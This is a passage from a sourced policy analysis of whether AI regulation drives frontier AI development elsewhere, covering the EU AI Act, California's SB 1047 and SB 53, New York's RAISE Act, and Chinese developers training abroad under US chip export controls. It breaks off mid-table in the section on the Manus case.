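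OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. Anthropic also has an office in Dublin and announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025. Much of the work there is sales, customer support and policy, so the expansion mainly shows that both companies want European customers. Both have hired researchers in Zurich, which is outside the EU. But the Act still applies to a company in Switzerland if it sells in the EU, and Google had built a large research center in Zurich long before the Commission proposed the law, so the hiring there should not be read as an escape from the Act.

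Mistral AI is a better example of development in the EU. Three researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in April 2023, two years after the Commission's proposal, and it became the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In July 2025 its chief executive joined dozens of other European executives in asking for a two-year pause on the Act, but Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models that same summer. The Digital Omnibus later gave these companies part of what they wanted. Mistral's example shows that founders with other options were willing to start a company in the EU after the Act was proposed, though it doesn't show that the Act was harmless.

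The code of practice gives developers an agreed way to meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Three of the five American developers with the most computing power signed the whole code. Of the other two, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports Meta's refusal.

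The European Commission says that the companies that signed are implementing the code, and that since 2025 the AI Office has been discussing with developers how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission has an interest in presenting its own law as a success, and signing is easy, so this evidence doesn't show how much the companies have changed their behavior. Still, most of the companies with the best opportunity to avoid Europe chose to cooperate with its regulator.

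Startups seemed more willing to leave. *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) asked 113 AI startups in six EU countries how they would respond to the draft Act. In the summary, 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU, but in the detailed results the figure is around 12%. The figures may differ because one is a share of startups and the other a share of answers. Startups could choose several answers and gave 142 in total, so 18 answers would be 16% of the startups but 13% of the answers.

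Neither figure shows how many startups were thinking of moving, because the survey counts them with those that might stop working on AI. Startups can also consider a move without committing to it, and groups that support AI companies organized the survey and used it to argue for narrower rules. About a third of the startups had not looked at the Act before they took part. Between 33% and 50% thought their product would count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. If the Commission's estimate was closer, many of the startups were worried about duties they would never have.

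Their concern about costs was reasonable, though. Half of those who gave an estimate expected compliance to cost between €160,000 and €330,000, which is a lot for a company with a handful of employees. Of the 15 venture capital firms that answered a separate questionnaire, 73% expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive.

One of those investors said it had moved its first major investment in a high-risk European AI startup to the United States "just for the risk of this kind of regulations". The investor called this a "flip", which usually means creating an American company to own the European one. A flip changes the legal seat but often leaves the staff where they are, and the startup would still have to comply with the Act for anything it sold in the EU. This single anonymous comment is direct evidence that the Act caused at least one such move, but it doesn't show how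 common they were.

### New startups and new patents

Larger datasets give conflicting results. Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI startups from 2005 to 2023 suggest that the Act discouraged founders. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the formation of AI startups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The result held up in several checks, including comparisons with the rest of the world. In the same data, the GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on AI startups.

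Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, using 4.7 million patent applications to the European Patent Office. About 102,000 of these concern core AI techniques such as neural networks.

| | New AI startups | AI patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Period before the proposal | 2005 to April 2021 | Average of 2016 to 2020 |
| Period after the proposal | April 2021 to 2023 | 2021 only |
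| Result for the EU | Significant fall relative to the US | +97.9% |
| Result for the US | Used as the comparison | +78.6% |
| Rest of the world | Used in additional checks | +102.3% |

The main problem with the startup result is that about 13 of the 32 months after the proposal fall within the American boom that followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. OpenAI, its main rivals and many investors in AI startups were based around San Francisco, so American startup formation would probably have grown faster than Europe's even without a European law. A comparison that ended in November 2022 would be more convincing. Crunchbase also tends to miss startups that have not yet raised money, which would make Europe look worse in the most recent years if its startups take longer to raise it.

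It is also unclear which rules could have deterred the founders. Liebl and Klein point out that the Commission's 2021 draft did not cover general-purpose AI. A fall that began in April 2021 would therefore have been a reaction to the high-risk rules, not to the duties on frontier models. Most of the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or later.

Timing is an even bigger problem for the patent result. The data end in 2021, and almost a third of that year had passed before the Commission published its proposal. Companies usually apply for a patent after months or years of research, so most applications in 2021 came from work that began before anyone had seen the draft. The EU did not adopt the Act until 2024. The figures show that European AI patenting was growing quickly when the Commission proposed the law, but they provide almost no evidence about the law's effect. European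 patenting also grew slightly more slowly than patenting in the rest of the world outside the United States.

Tomić and Dragičević tried to improve on the simple comparison by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the EU's record before the law. The United States made up half of the mix, and Britain, South Korea and Switzerland made up the rest. AI's share of patents rose by 3.8 percentage points more in Europe than in the mix. They then repeated the exercise for each of the 11 other countries in their pool, as if each had proposed the Act. The EU's result ranked seventh of the twelve, with a p-value of 0.58, so a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance. They acknowledge that they can't make stronger claims with only one year of data.

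They also looked for a brain drain by comparing where inventors live with where the companies applying for their patents are based. Every year from 2018 to 2022, European companies filed more patent applications for AI invented in America than American companies filed for AI invented in Europe.

| AI patents | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented in the EU, American applicant | 33.5 | 76.6 |
| Invented in the US, European applicant | 80.9 | 98.3 |
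| Difference in Europe's favor | 47.4 | 21.7 |

The counts include fractions because inventors and applicants in several countries can share a patent. Europe's advantage shrank by more than half over the period because American companies more than doubled their applications for European inventions. More importantly, the method cannot detect most emigration. A French researcher who moves to California and invents something for an American company counts as an American inventor with an American applicant. The results are good evidence that European companies employ inventors in America, but they don't show that Europe keeps its AI researchers.

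Tomić and Dragičević estimate that regulation explains 1.7% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, with a range of −4.0% to 9.7%, but this estimate has little bearing on the AI Act. They analyzed total research spending as a share of GDP in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. They measured regulation with the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which covers general obstacles to competition, not AI rules. The shares they assign to six factors also add up to about 155%, so the 1.7% should not be read as part of a total of 100%.

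The EU already trailed the US in digital research spending and AI startup investment when the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the Act can't have caused that gap. According to the patent study, EU companies have spent only 15% to 18% as much as American companies on research in digital services since 2010, with no visible break in the trend. Liebl and Klein cite a similar imbalance in 2021, when American startups received 53% of the world's investment in AI startups, Chinese startups 23% and EU startups 6%.

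Both results could be correct. Large industrial companies file many of Europe's patents and can afford compliance staff, whereas a €200,000 bill may deter a founder with no revenue. That would match the evidence on the GDPR, which reduced the number of new companies and products more clearly than it harmed established businesses. The EU also paired the AI Act with large subsidies for chips and digital research, and Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects. The subsidies might have supported patenting in established companies while the rules discouraged new companies.

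Neither result measures frontier training. A startup count treats a company that adds a chatbot to accounting software the same as Mistral, and developers often keep their most valuable training methods secret instead of patenting them. The missing startups might have included another developer like Mistral, but as with the GDPR, the data can't distinguish companies that were never founded from companies that located elsewhere.

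### Has the Act changed what developers do outside Europe?

The Act is likely to have a Brussels effect because developers generally offer the same model in Europe as elsewhere. If a company tests whether its model can help with biological weapons before releasing it in Europe, it has also tested the model that people use in the United States. Better protection against theft also makes the model safer for everyone, wherever the company stores it.

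Developers can more easily confine other duties to Europe. They can send documents to the AI Office without publishing them, or release a model in the United States first and complete the European paperwork later. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train models on the EU market, but American authors can read it too.

There is much less evidence that the Act has changed safety practices, partly because the largest developers had safety policies before the law required them. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 on testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones by May 2024, before the Act entered into force. The code of practice's safety chapter uses many of the same ideas, so the companies' policies also influenced the code. The tests these companies run on new models in 2026 may be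 ones they would have run without any law.

The Act has probably had more influence on how easily a company can abandon such practices. A developer that fell behind its rivals in 2024 could legally have cut back its testing. Doing so now would risk a fine of 3% of its worldwide revenue or the loss of the European market. This effect would be valuable even if testing looked the same as before, but it is hard to observe because it consists of cuts that companies decided not to make. American state laws have also begun to require some of the same practices, which makes the Act's separate contribution harder to identify.

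One possible way to test whether the code of practice matters is to compare the companies that signed it with Meta, which did not. If the code matters, the signatories should have improved their testing and documentation more than Meta has since 2025. The comparison would be imperfect, because Meta still has to comply with the Act and may differ from the others in many ways, but it would be better evidence than a list of signatures. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

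Other governments could also copy the Act, but Britain, the EU's nearest large neighbor, has not. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain chose not to regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to address this but had not done so when they wrote. Nobody seems to train frontier models in Britain, although its strong researchers, lighter AI rules and Google DeepMind's headquarters made it an obvious destination for developers who wanted to leave the EU because of the Act. Even if Britain's copyright law and electricity prices were more favorable, these developers would have little reason to move there, because they would still have to follow the Act to sell their models in the EU.

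## California's frontier AI bills and the threat to leave

California is a better test than the EU of whether strict rules push frontier development elsewhere. Few frontier developers do much of their research in the EU, so they had little to move out of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and a company could move to Texas without its staff having to change country or apply for visas.

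### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of these models fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

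Before training began, the developer had to have protections against theft of the model, a way to shut it down completely, and a written safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release or use the model. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

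If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

SB 1047 was stricter than the EU AI Act in several respects. Experts told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time (*Toward a Federal Framework*).

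### The companies' warnings

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

Frontier development would move only if engineers left. OpenAI was already a Delaware corporation with its offices in San Francisco, so it had little to gain by incorporating in another state. The letter also did not say that OpenAI itself would leave.

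Other companies made broader claims. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation there, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The startup investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The bill would not have applied directly to most startups, because very few spend $100 million on training a model. Y Combinator and the founders argued more convincingly that Meta and others might stop giving away models that startups build on.

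Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, took a different view. After asking for changes to an earlier draft, it told Newsom in August that the revised bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Anthropic probably wouldn't have said this if it expected the bill to drive it out of the state.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the software company Databricks who opposed the bill, warned about foreign competition rather than relocation. He told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by late 2026 the best open models were Chinese.

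### Would leaving have helped?

Wiener called the prospect of companies fleeing California a "tired argument". According to Fortune (2024), the bill would still apply to any business that offers its services to Californians, wherever it is headquartered. He also recalled that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had wrongly predicted that everyone would leave.

If Wiener was right, SB 1047 was a place-of-sale rule, unlike the driverless-car permit that Uber avoided by testing in Arizona. But the bill's duties apply to any "developer" of a covered model, without saying where the developer has to be located or do business. A court would have had to decide how far those duties reached.

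Two legal doctrines would have mattered. California's courts generally presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct outside the state, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the "dormant commerce clause", a principle that federal courts derive from the US Constitution, a state may not discriminate against or excessively burden trade between states. It still allows strict conditions on what people sell. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs.

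Suppose a developer had moved its headquarters, researchers and training computers to Texas after SB 1047 became law:

- *It sells the model to Californians.* The state would have had a strong case for enforcing the duties that apply before release, because the release happens partly in California.
- *It trains the model in Texas without a shutdown plan, then sells it in California.* The state could have compared this to the pork case and called the plan a condition of sale. But the bill didn't word the duty that way. It simply required the plan before training, so a court might have held that it stopped at the state border.
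- *It uses the model only inside the company, in Texas.* California would have had very little basis for applying the law.

Wiener's reply was therefore strongest for the duties on release and weakest for those on training and internal use. To escape the training and internal-use duties, a developer would have had to move the work itself, which is the expensive part. Moving only its headquarters would not have helped. The bill also directed courts to disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up to avoid liability unreasonably.

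A developer could have escaped more reliably by also giving up its Californian customers, but this would have been very expensive. California has about 39 million people and, according to OpenAI (2025), the world's fourth-largest economy. If a developer had $50 billion in annual revenue and earned only 5% of it in California, it would lose $2.5 billion a year. It would also have to block Californian employees of its customers in other states. A $300 million fine would be much cheaper, and the developer could avoid it by complying.

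### What became law

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
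| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability before training | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
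| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Own protections for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. The developer decides what the framework promises but must then follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. *California's SB 53*, a guide by the data policy nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, lists the shutdown requirement,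 the other duties before training, the audits and the steep fines among the most controversial provisions that Wiener left out of SB 53.

SB 53 still covers more than release in one respect, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 has no territorial clause either, so a developer that moved its research to Texas could dispute this duty too. But avoiding a summary four times a year is a weak reason to move a research division. The maximum fine of $1 million is also a weak reason, since Anthropic spends that much on computing roughly every 13 minutes, at a rate of about $40 billion a year.

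New York's law went through a similar process. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise copied most of SB 53, removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and Cooley notes that the state's financial regulator can add reporting duties. Large developers will also have to file a statement identifying their owners and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs.

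The RAISE Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState suggests that this wording could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause. It also reduces what a developer could gain by leaving California, because from January 2027 a company that moved to Texas would still have to meet most of the same duties to serve New Yorkers. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and it does require independent audits. The third link of the relocation argument, that other places keep weaker rules, is becoming less true for the American market as a whole.

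### Has anyone left?

OpenAI predicted that engineers would leave California under SB 1047, which never took effect. SB 53 is much weaker, so OpenAI could still have been right even if every developer stays under the new law. That outcome would show only that a modest disclosure law doesn't drive developers away, which few people doubted. By August 2025, OpenAI had softened its warning about state rules. It wrote that California might end up "lagging behind other states or even countries", and no longer predicted that engineers would leave.

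It is unclear whether any frontier developer has moved staff or research out of California since January 2026. Companies rarely publish how many researchers work in each office, and a company that disliked the law could respond gradually by doing more of its hiring in Seattle or New York. Less than a year has passed, which is also a short time for such a change to show.

A move out of California might have nothing to do with AI rules. Data centers need cheap land and a great deal of electricity, which is much more expensive in California than in Texas. OpenAI's Stargate project began in Abilene, Texas, and Elon Musk's xAI built its first large training center in Memphis, Tennessee. Both sites were under construction by the end of 2024, a year before SB 53 took effect, so training computers had already started moving away from the researchers who use them. Taxes can also lead founders to change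 their own residence or a company's official headquarters, often without moving a laboratory.

A company's change of headquarters can be misleading evidence about the effects of AI regulation, as Musk's companies show. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, citing a new California law on what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity. The next month he publicly supported SB 1047. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so a frontier developer now has a parent company in Texas, but the reason Musk gave for SpaceX's move was unrelated to AI regulation.

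### OpenAI's promise to stay

The best-documented threat to leave California concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to reorganize its business as a for-profit company. About $19 billion of its funding depended on the change, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware were investigating. According to SFist (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's executives had discussed moving out of California as a "last-ditch" option. OpenAI responded that it was "proud to be a California-based company" and had "no plans to leave" (quoted in Hoodline, *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025). Both accounts could be true, since executives can discuss an option without planning to use it.

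Leaving might not have solved OpenAI's problem. California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI would still have had to satisfy Delaware's attorney general as well.

OpenAI then used a promise to stay in California to help get its restructuring plan approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the company would stay and expand (Asianet Newsable). In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Bonta listed the commitment to stay, along with safety conditions, among the concessions the state had won, according to Fortune (2025).

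OpenAI made this promise four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, so the law evidently wasn't bad enough to stop it. But OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake in the restructuring and might have made the promise even under a much worse law. The promise also covers only the headquarters, not researchers or training computers, and is subject to the directors' legal duties to the company and its mission. The agreement even has a provision for leaving, which requires OpenAI to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters out of the state.

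### How a threat can work without a move

A threat to leave can help a company even if politicians think it is probably bluffing. According to the memorandum, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs in California and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to the state. A governor who thinks there is a 5% chance of the state losing all of that benefit because of a bill should count that risk as an expected loss of more than $50 million a year. The loss would also be visible and easy to blame on the governor, while nobody would notice a catastrophe that the bill prevented.

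The laws that passed fit this explanation. CSIS compared six state bills and found that the most demanding versions failed, while the more modest ones, which resemble existing industry practice, became law. Newsom was thinking about competitiveness. Before vetoing SB 1047, he warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by regulating too much, according to The Markup. If companies' warnings about leaving weakened the bill's successors, they reduced the law's safety benefit without any development moving.

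Alternatively, critics may have persuaded lawmakers that parts of SB 1047 were bad policy. In his veto message, as quoted by CSIS, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. His objection is a reason to want a different law, but not obviously a weaker one. Newsom then commissioned a report from outside experts, and SB 53 followed several of its recommendations.

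The individual provisions give some indication of which explanation is right. Critics had said that the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would hinder open models, whose developers cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. The objection seems reasonable, and no later state bill that CSIS examined includes the requirement. California kept the whistleblower protections, which had expert support, cost companies little and attracted few complaints.

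The removal of the audit requirement from SB 53 is the strongest evidence of industry pressure. Legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, although the experts' report called independent risk assessment "essential" for aligning companies' incentives with the public's welfare. CSIS cites the removal as an example of how fragile such requirements are when the industry opposes them. It is hard to explain as the result of persuasion on the merits, although lawmakers may have worried that there were too few qualified auditors.

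But companies also pressure lawmakers without threatening to leave, by hiring lobbyists, funding campaigns and threatening lawsuits. If threats to leave were decisive, lawmakers should have made the biggest concessions in California, where most of the developers are. Illinois, which has much less frontier development to lose, kept audits, but New York also has less to lose than California and dropped them. CSIS offers a simpler explanation for New York: once California had a law that companies could accept, other states found it easiest to copy.

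Both explanations are probably partly right. Reasonable criticism seems to explain the loss of the shutdown requirement, and industry pressure the loss of audits. There is no direct evidence of how much warnings that companies would leave added to that pressure. Letters or testimony showing that a legislator changed a vote because of the warnings would be such evidence.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

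In 2024, OpenAI mainly asked that Congress, rather than the states, regulate frontier models. In August 2025, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict as its own, which is a small part of what OpenAI requested.

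A company that objects to a place-of-sale rule would gain much more from a federal law overriding it than from moving its headquarters. The federal law would remove the duty in every state at once, without any company having to move or give up customers.

In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and President Trump has since tried to restrain the states. In an executive order that December, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold broadband funding and other grants from states that have them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws. By mid-June there was no sign that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld any money, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026).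 State lawmakers, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override would probably have to come from Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and create federal rules for frontier developers, with the same main elements as the state laws. Prominent members of both parties criticized it severely. Congress had passed no override by the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1.

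## Chinese AI companies that moved staff and training abroad

Chinese developers have moved much of their training abroad, and some Chinese startups have moved their headquarters and staff. Government rules were the main reason, which makes this the clearest case of regulation changing where AI work happens. But these rules restricted access to chips and investors, and none required companies to make their models safer.

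### Training in Southeast Asia

The United States has used export controls to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Export controls let a government forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign places or people. Chinese chips can't make up for the lost supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough of the fast memory these chips need.

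Data centers in Southeast Asia could buy Nvidia's best chips, so Chinese developers began training there. Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, have done parts of the training for their Qwen and Doubao models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechSpot. The shift began in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The developers usually rent chips from non-Chinese companies. Data center staff quoted in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经, call the arrangement "train abroad, infer at home". Companies train models overseas, then serve customers from data centers in China, since running a model takes less computing power than training it.

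Some of these projects are large. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion and, by rated speed, equals roughly 80,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all Chinese developers together need about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training. That estimate is probably too low for the much larger models of 2026, because it starts from the computing DeepSeek disclosed for a model it released in 2024. Even so, a single Malaysian project could supply a sizable share of the computing China uses for training.

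Nobody knows exactly how much computing Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that it could be between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If they rented even the lower amount entirely outside the United States, it would take up about a fifth of all AI computing outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that its totals for China leave out this rented capacity. China's share of the world's AI computing power, about 10% by location, therefore understates what its developers can use.

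The most disputed case is Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" suggests that the US government was inferring the chips' purpose. Moonshot may also have used restricted chips in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract, obtained by Bloomberg, for Moonshot to rent 32 servers, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

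### Renting a chip and buying one

American export controls were designed around goods that cross borders. If a Malaysian company lawfully buys a chip and keeps it in Malaysia, a developer in Beijing can send data there and get back a trained model. 财经 explains that this was generally legal in itself, but it became illegal if a company on a US blacklist rented the computing power without a license, if the customer hid behind a shell company, or if someone smuggled the chips into China.

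One argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad was that a data center can cut off a tenant, whereas a company that has imported a chip can use it for years. Another was that the rent goes to operators who buy American hardware. The argument against was that a trained model is just as capable wherever the chips were, and the US government aimed to slow the development of Chinese models.

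The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have treated overseas leasing to Chinese customers as a violation, according to TechSpot, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would treat remote access like the export of a chip. The bill was still before the Senate in August 2026.

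The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, issued a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out how it works:

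- A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is. The duty also applies if a data center takes on such customers later.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. ByteDance's Malaysian plan would be more than a hundred times over it.
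- Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license, which takes them to mid-February 2027.
- Suppliers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

BIS could still approve some of these arrangements, since the rule requires a license rather than banning them outright. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and new licensing rules.

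Malaysia's government responded that its data centers must comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021 and depends on American chips to equip those centers. A country that receives relocated work may not be free to keep its rules weak if another country controls something the work needs.

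### Evidence that the controls caused the move

Companies also have reasons besides regulation to use data centers abroad. American technology companies have invested in Southeast Asia too, for land, electricity and a foothold in growing markets, according to Wen (2026), *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China and would need some computing near them under any rules. Moonshot looked at European data centers mainly for capacity to run models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

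Those reasons don't explain why training in particular moved abroad after the H20 restriction. TechSpot reports that DeepSeek, which had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans, kept its full-scale training in China. This is only one company, but it did what we would expect if a chip shortage led the others to move their training abroad.

In November 2026, a few days before BIS announced a rule restricting the rental of chips, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity because they feared new restrictions. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week the rule was announced, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule therefore made at least one developer give up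 overseas capacity, after an earlier restriction on buying chips had sent training abroad.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI is already late with its next flagship model, partly because of the new rule and partly because American developers have become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

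Only the training computers moved. The researchers could stay in China because they can run a job in Johor from Beijing. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes meeting Moonshot's researchers at the company's Beijing headquarters. Their employer and their knowledge of how to build models remained under Chinese jurisdiction.

### Manus and the move to Singapore

The November rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese developer could therefore try to avoid it by moving the whole company, including the parent, to a country such as Singapore. Some Chinese startups had already moved for other reasons. The case of Manus, the best-known of them, shows how far the Chinese government will go to keep such a company from coming under foreign ownership.

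Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a company with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. Manus ran largely on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the company was not a frontier developer. In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million. By that summer the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore. It reportedly took about 40 core technical staff there and laid off most of the rest of its roughly 120 employees in China.

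Manus had several reasons to leave China, mainly American restrictions on investment. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain kinds of AI, and it reportedly questioned Benchmark about its investment in Manus. Benchmark's lawyers reportedly thought the deal was allowed because Manus built on other companies' models instead of training its own. Even so, a headquarters in Singapore would make future American investors less nervous. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China, and most of Manus's paying customers were elsewhere. Manus had been preparing a Chinese version with Alibaba but dropped the plan.

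In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The Chinese authorities then stepped in:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | The Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment |
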